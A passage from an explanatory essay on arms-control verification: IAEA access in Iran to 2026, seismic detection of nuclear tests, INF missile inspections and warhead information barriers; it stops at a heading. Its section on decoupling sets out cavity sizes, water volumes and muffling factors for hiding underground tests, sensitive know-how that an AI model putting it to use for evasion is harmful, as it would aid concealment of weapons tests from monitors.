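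Monitoring centrifuge production mattered more for completeness. Inspectors used cameras and seals to monitor the production of rotor tubes and bellows, the fast-spinning parts that are hardest to manufacture. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges, so if inspectors know how many rotors a country has made and can account for each one, they have good reason to believe that there is no such plant. Inspectors also tracked uranium from the ore-processing plants. The American advisers of 1946 had hoped to control hidden plants through their ore supply, and tracking the uranium did something similar without requiring ownership of the mines.

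These measures required money as well as Iran's consent. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of the measures and the Additional Protocol in Iran at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million. That is roughly a hundred times what inspecting Iraq cost each year in the 1980s, according to Dillon's figures and without adjusting for inflation.

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the agreement's monitoring measures. It also stopped following a rule it had accepted in 2003, which required it to tell the agency about a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. For a time it left cameras running but withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras. The table shows what inspectors lost at each stage.

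| What inspectors could check | January 2016 to February 2021 | February 2021 to June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared stocks of enriched uranium | Yes | Yes | No |
| Production of centrifuges | Yes | No | No |
| Undeclared places, under the Additional Protocol | Yes | No | No |
| Plans for new plants, from the decision to build | Yes | No | No |

During the middle period, the agency could still weigh Iran's declared uranium but had largely lost its means of looking for a hidden plant. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi* reported that Iran also barred some of the inspectors who knew most about enrichment. A state may refuse individual inspectors under its safeguards agreement, so Iran could widen the gap in expertise between itself and the inspectors without closing any sites.

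### The undeclared sites

In 2018 the agency began investigating places where Iran had never declared any nuclear work. Israeli agents had taken a large archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse that January, and in September Israel's prime minister publicly named another warehouse, at Turquzabad. Iran had removed containers from the Turquzabad warehouse by the time inspectors took samples there in early 2019, but the samples still contained particles of processed uranium.

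By May 2025 the agency had concluded that Turquzabad and two other places, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian, had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The IAEA's May 31 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), says that Iran had sanitised sites and given no technically credible explanation for the evidence of nuclear material there.

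Lavisan-Shian shows that inspectors can't always rely on traces. Iran had razed the buildings and removed soil by the time inspectors first took samples there in June 2004, and the laboratories found no nuclear material. The agency had to make its later case about the site from other evidence. Cleaning is known to have failed at Kalaye and Turquzabad, but nobody can count the sites where it worked and no defector or stolen document led inspectors there. Cleaning is therefore unreliable, but its failure rate is unknown.

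The agency's full assessment came more than 20 years after the work at these sites, and it mainly established what Iran had done in the past. Because of that assessment, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on June 12, 2025.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the loss of access

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on June 22. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

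Inspectors had known the declared stock well until then. In a later report under the same title, issued in November 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on June 13. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60 percent. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of that and calculated the other 8 kg from the plants' past operating records.

If all 440.9 kg of the uranium was enriched to 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. A plant would have to remove only about 33 of every 100 atoms to enrich it to roughly 90 percent. The uranium is also easy to move because, as solid uranium hexafluoride, it would fill about 130 litres, less than a bathtub. However, Iran would have to divide it among many small cylinders to prevent a chain reaction.

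Inspections partly resumed that autumn. On September 9, 2025, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an understanding in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return to all declared sites. Iran agreed to report on the bombed plants and the material in them "at the earliest possible time". It did not provide that report, but it let inspectors into the Bushehr power station and several undamaged facilities in Tehran.

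On November 20 the board asked Grossi to report regularly on the stockpile and on Iran's compliance with six earlier Security Council resolutions, which require Iran to suspend enrichment. The resolutions had come back into force in September under a clause of the 2015 agreement, though Iran disputes this. Iran ended the Cairo understanding the same day the board acted. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Araghchi said the board's resolution had disrupted cooperation.

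Iran nevertheless allowed some further visits. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the strikes, except a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material. They had not visited any of the bombed facilities. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped. Inspectors returned to Bushehr from June 1 to 3, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated June 4, states that the agency could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium.

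Little had changed by November. Inspectors visited Bushehr again from September 12 to 15, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). On November 19, Grossi told the board that Bushehr was the only site inspected in the last quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but it had not checked Iran's for 17 months.

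The 440.9 kg figure is therefore for June 13, 2025, and nobody outside Iran has measured the stock since. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the agency has said it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site.

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing started. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network there, but the agency still does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

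### Iran's reasons and the board's response

Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and asked for assurances that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned.

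Iran's objection has some merit, because an inspector's report on where the uranium is would be useful to anyone planning to bomb it. The United States, which carried out some of the strikes, is one of the four governments pressing hardest for inspections in Iran, along with its allies Britain, France and Germany. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four governments reply that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out. Grossi argues that Iran cannot legally make its obligations conditional on the removal of threats. Iran has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and says that it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit.

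The board's finding of June 2025 obliged it to report Iran to the Security Council, but it put this off at meeting after meeting to give Iran time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to report Iran on September 9, 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action by the Council.

### What inspectors can do from outside

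Without access, the IAEA still has its records, what other governments tell it and commercial satellite images. It used the images to identify damage at Natanz and at a heavy-water plant. In February 2026 it also told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Such vehicles could be removing uranium or delivering cement. The IAEA acknowledged that month that it could not confirm the purpose of the activity it saw at bombed plants such as Natanz and Fordow without going there.

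Better inspectors would not solve this, because a bomb designer looking at the same photograph would see the same lorry. The American reward suggests that even a state with bombs, satellites and large intelligence services does not know everything it wants to know about the programme. At Kalaye the inspectors overcame a large knowledge gap because they could take wipe samples from the walls. In 2026 they know more about centrifuges than they did then, but Iran won't let them in to take samples.

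Inspectors can still report when they lost sight of the material. This is a warning, since a state that wanted to make a bomb from its declared uranium would have to shut them out or risk discovery. But a state that fears another air raid may also shut them out, so the warning does not reveal what Iran intends. The agency also cannot make Iran reopen the sites. Only governments can try, through bargaining, sanctions or force, though the use of force in 2025 ended the inspections that were still taking place.

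If Iran readmits inspectors, they can recover some of what they have lost. They could weigh the uranium it presents and measure its enrichment, and if all 440.9 kg were there, the gap in the record would matter much less. If Iran said that part of the stock lay under rubble or had escaped when a bomb hit, inspectors might have to dig out a collapsed tunnel to check. Even a small missing part could matter, because one significant quantity at 60 percent is about 42 kg of uranium, less than a tenth of the total. Inspectors have no earlier count of the centrifuges made since February 2021, so they would have to start from Iran's own declaration, much as they started from North Korea's in 1992.

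## Detecting nuclear tests when the tester tries to hide them

Iran can keep inspectors out of a tunnel, but no state can keep the shock wave from an underground nuclear test inside its borders. The shock wave is a signature, a physical trace of an activity that an outsider can measure. Seismologists can record it thousands of kilometres away without the tester's permission and without knowing how to build a bomb. Since 1959 they have also had to allow for testers who deliberately weaken the shock wave.

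### How seismologists recognise an explosion

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. This produces mainly compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other and produce mainly shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) gives the strength of an earthquake's compressional waves as only about a fifth that of its shear waves. An explosion's waves also come from a smaller source than an earthquake's, so more of their energy is at high frequencies.

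Seismologists could rule out over 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as nuclear tests because they were too deep or in an implausible place. The deepest nuclear tests had been at about 2.5 km, while many earthquakes start more than 10 km down. Small events are harder to screen because there are so many. By the office's figures, about 183 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occurred under Soviet land each year, and about 4,000 of magnitude 2.5 or more. Mining companies also set off large chemical explosions, usually as a rapid series of small charges, which can leave a recognisable pattern in the record.

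Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of how much the ground moves, so one whole step means ten times as much movement. It gives a rough estimate of an explosion's yield, the energy it releases, which physicists express in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) uses these formulas, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y (in geologically stable regions)

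magnitude = 4.05 + log₁₀ Y (in tectonically active regions)

An explosion of magnitude 4 therefore has a yield of about 350 tons in a stable region and 890 tons in an active one, where the rock absorbs more of the energy. A seismologist who uses the formula for the wrong type of region will misjudge the yield by a factor of 2.5.

Radioactive gas can show whether an underground explosion was nuclear or chemical, which seismic waves can't. Splitting atoms produces radioactive xenon, which hardly reacts with anything and can seep to the surface through cracks in the rock. Detecting the right mixture of xenon isotopes is strong evidence of a nuclear test. Finding none doesn't rule out a test, since the gas may have stayed underground. The search also has to be quick, because half of the commonly measured isotope xenon-133 decays in a little over five days.

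### Muffling a test

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and proposed a worldwide network of monitoring posts to verify a test ban. Within about a year, American physicists had worked out how a country might evade the network, using a method called decoupling. If a bomb explodes in a large underground cavity, the hot gas spreads its pressure over a wide area of wall. The rock then springs back instead of melting and cracking, and much less of the energy goes into seismic waves.

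An early paper, *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, calculated that a 1.7-kiloton explosion in a cavity in salt would produce a signal about 300 times smaller than the one measured from Rainier, an American test of the same yield in volcanic rock. To check the theory, the Americans set off chemical explosives in a salt dome, some in cavities and some packed tightly into the rock.

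The first decoupled nuclear explosion, Sterling, followed on December 3, 1966, according to *Project Sterling. Project manager's report*. A device with a yield of 380 tons exploded in a cavity about 17 metres in radius, which a 5.3-kiloton explosion had left in Mississippi salt two years earlier. Calculations just before the test predicted that the cavity would reduce the seismic signal by a factor of about 125, but the measured factor was about 72.

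In 1976 the Soviet Union tried the same thing at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, with 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 metres across. The cavity was too small for that yield, and the signal fell only by a factor of 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion. According to the National Research Council, news reports at the time said that analysts had promptly identified it as a decoupled test. Later computer models that matched the Sterling data predicted that the signal at Azgir would fall by a factor of 50 to 65.

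The table applies these factors to a five-kiloton test in a stable region.

| How the bomb explodes | Signal reduced by | Resembles an ordinary test of | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| In close contact with the rock | 1 | 5,000 tons | 5.1 |
| In a cavity, with the Azgir factor | 12 to 15 | 330 to 420 tons | about 4.0 |
| In a cavity, with the Sterling factor | 72 | 70 tons | 3.3 |
| In a cavity, with the early theoretical factor | 300 | 17 tons | 2.7 |

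Even the Sterling factor would make a five-kiloton test look like a large mining blast. But that factor applies to low frequencies. According to the National Research Council, a cavity that reduces a 10-kiloton explosion's signal by a factor of 70 at low frequencies reduces it by a factor of only about 15 at 10 cycles per second. Stations within several hundred kilometres can often record such frequencies, so placing more stations near a test site makes decoupling less useful.

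### What the evader has to build

To fully decouple a five-kiloton explosion in salt, a state needs a spherical cavity about 73 metres across and 900 metres down. The cheapest way to remove the roughly 200,000 cubic metres of salt is to dissolve it, which takes about 1.4 million cubic metres of fresh water. The state must then dispose of the brine unnoticed. It must also pump the cavity dry, because an explosion in brine would not be decoupled. Operators of commercial salt caverns avoid leaving them empty because they may collapse.

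A nuclear explosion can make the cavity, as it did for the Sterling test, but that explosion has to be 14 to 20 times larger than the test the cavity will later hide. The National Research Council considers every existing cavity that was made this way and is large enough to matter to be known and easy to watch.

Many states would have to use hard rock, since there is no thick salt at the Russian, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani test sites and no known salt in North Korea. Digging in hard rock is slower and more expensive, and small chemical explosions there have reduced the seismic signal by factors of only 20 to 40. The National Research Council thinks a cautious cheat would count on a factor of no more than 10 to 20 and stay below 500 tons. Muffling the signal also makes xenon more likely to leak, because a decoupled test doesn't melt the surrounding rock as an ordinary underground test does,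 and cracks in hard rock don't heal.

Seismologists have found ways to counter several other tricks for hiding a test. In one case, a Soviet explosion of about half a kiloton came about a minute after a large earthquake. The earthquake hid it on the ordinary Norwegian recording, but the explosion stood out when analysts kept only the high frequencies. Another proposed trick was to fire a series of explosions that would resemble an earthquake. This might have worked when analysts compared waves at only two periods, but modern instruments record a much wider range of periods.

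In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment thought a determined state could probably build a salt cavity to muffle a test of up to 10 kilotons, and that nobody had shown that seismologists could reliably identify such "decoupled" tests below 1 or 2 kilotons. By 2012 the National Research Council's seismologists did not consider hidden tests of 1 to 10 kilotons credible for the countries that worried the United States. They credited the many sensitive instruments that had gone into service since 1988.

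Their reply to those who suspected secret Soviet tests is less reassuring than it sounds. They pointed out that a Norwegian station had recorded one of the suspected tests, a 1979 explosion of about 300 tons in a Ukrainian coal mine. But Western seismologists apparently didn't know what had caused the signal until *The New York Times* reported the explosion in 1992.

This history gives some support to the 1946 parity claim, that inspectors must be as inventive as those they inspect. The detecting side had physicists who thought of decoupling before anyone is known to have used it to cheat. The Sterling test also needed a nuclear device, so only a state with bombs could have measured the decoupling factor. But once that state published the result, seismologists anywhere could use it.

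### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all tests, but seismologists could not always distinguish a small test from an earthquake. Inspectors would therefore have to visit some of the doubtful sites. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on AI agreements, that neither number came from a seismologist. Each government was judging how much doubt it could accept, and the Soviets also had to consider how much spying the visits might allow.

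Suppose 20 events in a year remain unexplained, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and recognise any test site they visit. They have a 92 percent chance of catching at least one test with seven visits, and a 60 percent chance with three. If only one of the 20 events is a test, the chances fall to 35 and 15 percent. A statistician can calculate these chances, but not which of them would deter a government or how much harm one undetected test would do.

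The talks failed partly over the number of inspections, but the two sides had other disagreements too. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and each side relied on its own intelligence to check it, as Mayhew and colleagues recount. Under a full ban with three inspections a year, a cheat might have got away with a few small underground tests. Instead, underground tests remained legal, and both countries continued them for decades.

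Sceptics can fairly answer that a ban nobody can fully check restrains only honest states. The paper *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable ban on all tests "a contradiction in terms", because no technology can rule out very small ones. The Office of Technology Assessment accepts this technical limit but considers verification adequate if the treaty's benefits outweigh whatever a cheat could gain from tests too small to detect.

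### Measuring each other's explosions in 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The American Senate still had not approved the treaty in the 1980s, amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. Much of the dispute was about geology. American analysts had derived their formula for estimating the size of an explosion from American and French tests, but the Soviets tested in Kazakhstan, where the rock carries seismic waves better than in Nevada. If analysts did not correct for this, a lawful test there could look like a violation.

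NRDC, the environmental group that criticised the IAEA's detection goals, helped obtain better data. Under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, it set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site. One station clearly recorded a 10-ton chemical explosion 255 km away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time.

The governments went further in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans put a cable in a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave them the yield without seismology. Seismologists could then compare the result with distant recordings of the same explosion. The governments agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered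 into force in December 1990.

The analysts had no explosion of known size in Soviet rock to compare against, so a more sensitive seismometer could not have settled the argument. Only the Soviet Union could provide such an explosion, and it had a reason to if it was complying with the limit.

### The network and the people who built it

Many of the seismologists who monitored tests came from countries without nuclear weapons. A group of instruments in Norway recorded a 250-ton Soviet test from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times stronger than the background noise. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) used distant recordings to estimate the size of 96 explosions at one Soviet site. Norwegian seismologists had been watching China's Lop Nur site for several days as an experiment when China tested a bomb there on October 5, 1993 (Fyen and Ringdal 1993, *The Lop Nor nuclear explosion of 5 October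 1993*). Sweden proposed the international group of experts that worked out, from 1976, how countries could share seismic data. The Norwegians had American funding, however, so non-nuclear states did not do this work alone.

Their efforts led to the International Monitoring System, a network built to detect violations of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans every nuclear explosion. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs the network from Vienna. As of February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities had been certified. They include seismometers, underwater microphones, sensors for very low-pitched sound in the air, and stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gas.

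The network can detect tests of about 500 tons or more, and it detected all six of North Korea's, according to a CTBTO (2026) statement of February 6. The first, in 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1, which implies a yield of about 450 tons by the formula for stable regions. Most outside estimates are below one kiloton. The sixth, in 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1, and estimates of its yield range from roughly 100 to 250 kilotons. But North Korea announced these tests and isn't known to have muffled them, so they are little evidence of how well the network would detect a test by a country determined to hide it.

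### The event of June 22, 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He also said China had prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to conceal its testing (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

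The CTBTO said the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later, the American official Christopher Yeaw gave more details, including a magnitude of 2.75. The CTBTO then said in a second statement that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below 500 tons, and could not determine their cause from this data. The station that recorded them was in Kazakhstan, more than 700 km from Lop Nur. According to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), the ten known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, so even the smallest moved the ground about 140 times as much as a magnitude 2.75 event.

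The magnitude of 2.75 is compatible with the American account. By the two formulas, it corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of 20 to 50 tons. If China had muffled the test by a factor of 10 to 20, the true yield would be between 200 tons and 1 kiloton. But the magnitude fits an earthquake just as well. By a formula in the Office of Technology Assessment's study, about 100,000 earthquakes of at least that size occur worldwide each year.

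The seismic waves give the accusation some support. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological foundation, found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. It added that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially in data from a single good station, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the claim. The seismologist Dando told NPR (2026) much the same. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite images were also inconclusive.

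In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the seismic records again by comparing waveforms. He lists three possibilities, which are that a test was too small for the network to detect, that the network's analysts missed a test, or that there was no test. The United States may have secret intelligence that would show which is true, but the public evidence does not justify concluding that a nuclear test took place.

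It is too late to look for xenon from a test in 2020. Longer-lived residue would still be underground, but inspectors would have to drill for it at the site. The treaty provides for short-notice inspections, which would be the best way to settle the dispute, but only once it is in force. The United States, which made the accusation, and China, the accused, have both helped keep it from entering into force by not ratifying it.

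Yeaw, by contrast, argued that a treaty becomes "a fig leaf" if its monitors can't detect low-yield tests, according to GPS Daily's *US says will match alleged Chinese low yield nuclear tests*. He has a point, because small tests can be useful. Liang cites the National Research Council's judgement that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, and that tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help to improve some designs. But at sites with records of earlier explosions, analysts can look for matching waveforms and may be able to detect tests of a few tons, far below the 500-ton figure.

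American officials were holding quiet talks with China in September 2026 amid doubts about its compliance with the test ban, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), which quotes *The Wall Street Journal*. The same month, the United States set off chemical explosives and released tracer gases in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting decoupled tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). An earlier explosion in the series, in October 2023, used 16.3 tonnes of explosive, and Los Alamos National Laboratory lists another for 2027.

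## Checking missiles and warheads without seeing their design

Seismic waves reveal roughly how large a nuclear explosion was but very little about how the bomb worked. An inspector with a radiation detector beside a missile or warhead can learn much more, so states have looked for ways to let inspectors check weapons without revealing their design.

### Counting missiles under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspectors counted the missiles at declared bases, watched the two countries destroy them, and came back at short notice to check that no more had appeared. Each country made 60 of these short-notice visits in the first three years, sending at most ten inspectors for at most 24 hours each time. By the end of May 1991, both had destroyed all the missiles they had declared.

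The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 km put it outside the treaty. The SS-20 had two stages and three warheads, and the SS-25 had three stages and one warhead, but their first stages, canisters and railcars looked alike. The Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s at a plant in Votkinsk, in the Urals, and was still assembling SS-25s there. The Americans worried that an SS-20 might leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister.

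The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how American inspectors checked missiles leaving the Soviet plant at Votkinsk without going inside. From July 1988, they lived at Votkinsk and watched the plant's gate day and night. They weighed and measured any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. They could also use an imaging device, which Soviet negotiators had proposed, to find the length and diameter of a missile in its canister. The second stage of the banned SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of the permitted SS-25 was 3.07 metres, so a difference of 20 centimetres could show which missile it was. Eight times a year, the inspectors could choose a canister to have opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket motor plant in Utah. The arrangement mostly worked, although Lifflander (2015) recalls a "missile crisis" at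 Votkinsk in March 1990, when the departure of one SS-25 strained relations.

At missile bases, the inspectors measured neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that a canister with three warheads gives off a different pattern of fast neutrons from a canister with one. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both kinds of missile at Soviet bases, and Soviet escorts confirmed the data. Later inspectors used these measurements as benchmarks. If a canister's reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open it. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened whatever its reading was.

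The margin could be so wide because three similar warheads emit about three times as many neutrons as one. Such a coarse measurement also reveals little about how a warhead is built.

Both countries had built such missiles and warheads, but the inspectors hardly needed that experience. Anyone can learn to read a scale, and the neutron benchmarks came from the Soviet missiles themselves. The experience probably mattered more in the negotiations, which required knowing which differences between the two missiles would be hard to disguise and which measurements each side could allow without revealing secrets. A country with no missiles could therefore have carried out these inspections, but would have found it harder to write the rules for them.

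The inspection rights expired in 2001. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of breaking it. Mayhew and colleagues put much of the blame on the parties' failure to make full use of the commission the treaty provided for such disputes.

### Why warheads are harder to check

Treaties have limited nuclear warheads mainly by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them, which are large and so easier to count. Mayhew and colleagues explain that negotiators mainly wanted to prevent a surprise attack, for which stored warheads are no use. Even New START left out stored warheads and shorter-range "tactical" ones. A treaty to reduce those would require inspectors to identify the warheads themselves. Satellites can't help much with this because they can't distinguish nuclear weapons from conventional ones, as *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*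 (2025) points out.

The measurements that would identify a warhead also reveal its design. The energies of the warhead's gamma rays show which isotopes it contains and in what proportions. A neutron image shows the shape and arrangement of its parts. Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on helping other states make nuclear weapons also applies to what the nuclear-weapon states show the IAEA.

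Nuclear-armed states also have secrets to keep from one another, such as how much explosive force they can get from a warhead of a given weight. The agency once sent weapons engineers with security clearances to examine Libya's drawings and what remained of South Africa's bombs, but both countries had given up their programmes. A state that means to keep most of its arsenal has much more to lose from such a visit.

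### Inside an information barrier

An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. A typical check goes like this:

1. The two sides agree on a question, such as whether a container holds more than 2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium.
2. The host's staff place the closed container in front of the detector.
3. The detector records the radiation and sends the data to a processor, which neither side can read.
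4. The processor compares the result with the agreed threshold and lights a green or a red lamp.
5. The device deletes the data.

Suppose the container holds 4 kg. The inspector sees a green lamp but can't tell whether the mass is 4 kg or 2.1 kg, so the true mass stays secret. But the host could also remove 1.9 kg beforehand and still get a green lamp. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, consider this a general weakness of such thresholds, because once the parties agree on them, the host knows exactly what cheating would go undetected.

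The host also has to be sure that the device doesn't store or transmit the secret data, while the inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged the green lamp, for instance with a hidden switch. If the inspector supplies the device, the host will want to take it apart before letting it near a warhead, and the inspector will then wonder what the host did to it. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes this deadlock in talks between the United States, Russia and the IAEA. The two governments would have checked any equipment from the agency by methods they would not disclose. If they disliked what they found, they might have kept the equipment without saying why.

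Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, suggest that the inspecting side could supply a batch of identical devices and the host could take apart all but two to check for rigging. If the inspecting side has rigged two of ten devices, the chance that the host spares exactly those two is 1 in 45. If it has rigged only one, the chance that the host spares it is 1 in 5.

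This only works if the host can recognise a rigged device when taking it apart. A modern chip has millions of components, and they are far too small for X-ray imaging to show them all. Some researchers have therefore proposed using computers from the 1980s.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to put an information barrier into practice between 1996 and 2002. The two governments had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than their arsenals required, some of it still shaped as weapon parts. They wanted the IAEA to monitor the surplus permanently to show everyone that it would not go back into bombs.

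Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, recounts that the partners considered checking that the objects were real warheads or warhead parts. They decided against it because it raised far greater security concerns, and because the IAEA would have needed authenticated reference warheads for comparison. They settled for checking the material, whatever it had been part of. Their barrier answered three questions about a closed container:

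- Does it contain plutonium?
- Is there at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as in American and Russian weapons?
- Is the mass above a threshold agreed for that facility?

A gamma-ray detector answered the first two questions, and a neutron counter helped answer the third. The device switched itself off if anyone opened it while it was in secure mode. The partners never developed a version for uranium.

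They also never used the device for a real inspection. Shea and Mayhew both blame politics above all. A separate American-Russian agreement on plutonium in 2000 drew attention away from the project, and the governments of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin cared less about it than their predecessors. In September 2002 they declared the study complete, and nobody negotiated the agreements needed to apply it.

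Shea and Mayhew give different impressions of how close the project was to working. Shea quotes the partners' final report, which found no technical problem that would prevent the agency from doing the job. Mayhew lists several matters the partners had not settled, including the cost (unofficially about $10 million a year), the conditions under which the agency could stop monitoring the material, and how each party would make sure the equipment was genuine.

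American and Russian scientists kept working on the prototype and demonstrated it in 2009, and later tests satisfied Russian security officials. That is good evidence that hosts can trust a barrier to keep their secrets. It is less clear whether inspectors can trust one, because the IAEA would still have had to authenticate the equipment for itself.

### Britain and Norway swap roles

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began studying in 2007 how a state without nuclear weapons could help verify that another state had dismantled one. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010) describes a week-long exercise in Norway in June 2009. To avoid leaking secrets, the two countries swapped roles. The Norwegians played "Torland", a nuclear state that had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania", a state without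 nuclear weapons. The exercise used a mock bomb containing a piece of radioactive cobalt.

The inspectors had to follow the radioactive part from the complete bomb to a guarded store without seeing it. They checked rooms for hidden radioactive material, put seals on containers and walls, and used an information barrier that the two countries had designed together. The Norwegians supplied the seals, so the inspectors added a blob of glittery adhesive to each one. Nobody could reproduce the random pattern of the glitter, so the inspectors compared photographs of it to check that each seal was still the original.

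The barrier gave a green light all four times, and the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had passed through the whole process. But they could not confirm that the object had been a bomb in the first place. The British and Norwegian teams call this the "initialisation problem". The barrier could show only that the container held the right kind of radioactive material, and the host supplied the bomb's paperwork.

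The exercise had other problems. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal the vehicles. Covers that hid secret tools could also have hidden stolen material. At times there were more inspectors than escorts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. Nobody checked the host's equipment for tampering, because this was assumed to have been done already.

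In December 2010 the exercise moved to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, and this time the Norwegians were the inspectors. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the British hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. They provided no building plans, would not discuss how the containers were made, and described the facility in ambiguous terms. The Norwegians left unable to identify how someone might divert material, judge how well the seals and radiation detector would work, or develop a suitable inspection plan.

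The exercises don't show whether the British did better as inspectors because they knew how a weapons plant works, since the hosts in 2010 were also much less helpful and the Norwegians were only on a preparatory visit. The success in 2009 is equally weak evidence that a state without nuclear weapons can inspect successfully, because the inspectors that year came from a state that had them. The two governments concluded that a state without nuclear weapons could help track a warhead through dismantlement, but they were unsure what it could contribute to confirming that the warhead was real.

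In 2009, both teams noticed that relations became friendlier over the week. This doesn't always happen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily participants' confidence could be disrupted.

Britain and Norway also tested their barrier on real plutonium in 2012, using samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, and then modified it to make it more accurate. By 2015 it could confirm in a laboratory that plutonium was weapons-grade, but the two countries were still working out how to interpret its result for an unknown object in the field.

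### Proof without measurement of the secret

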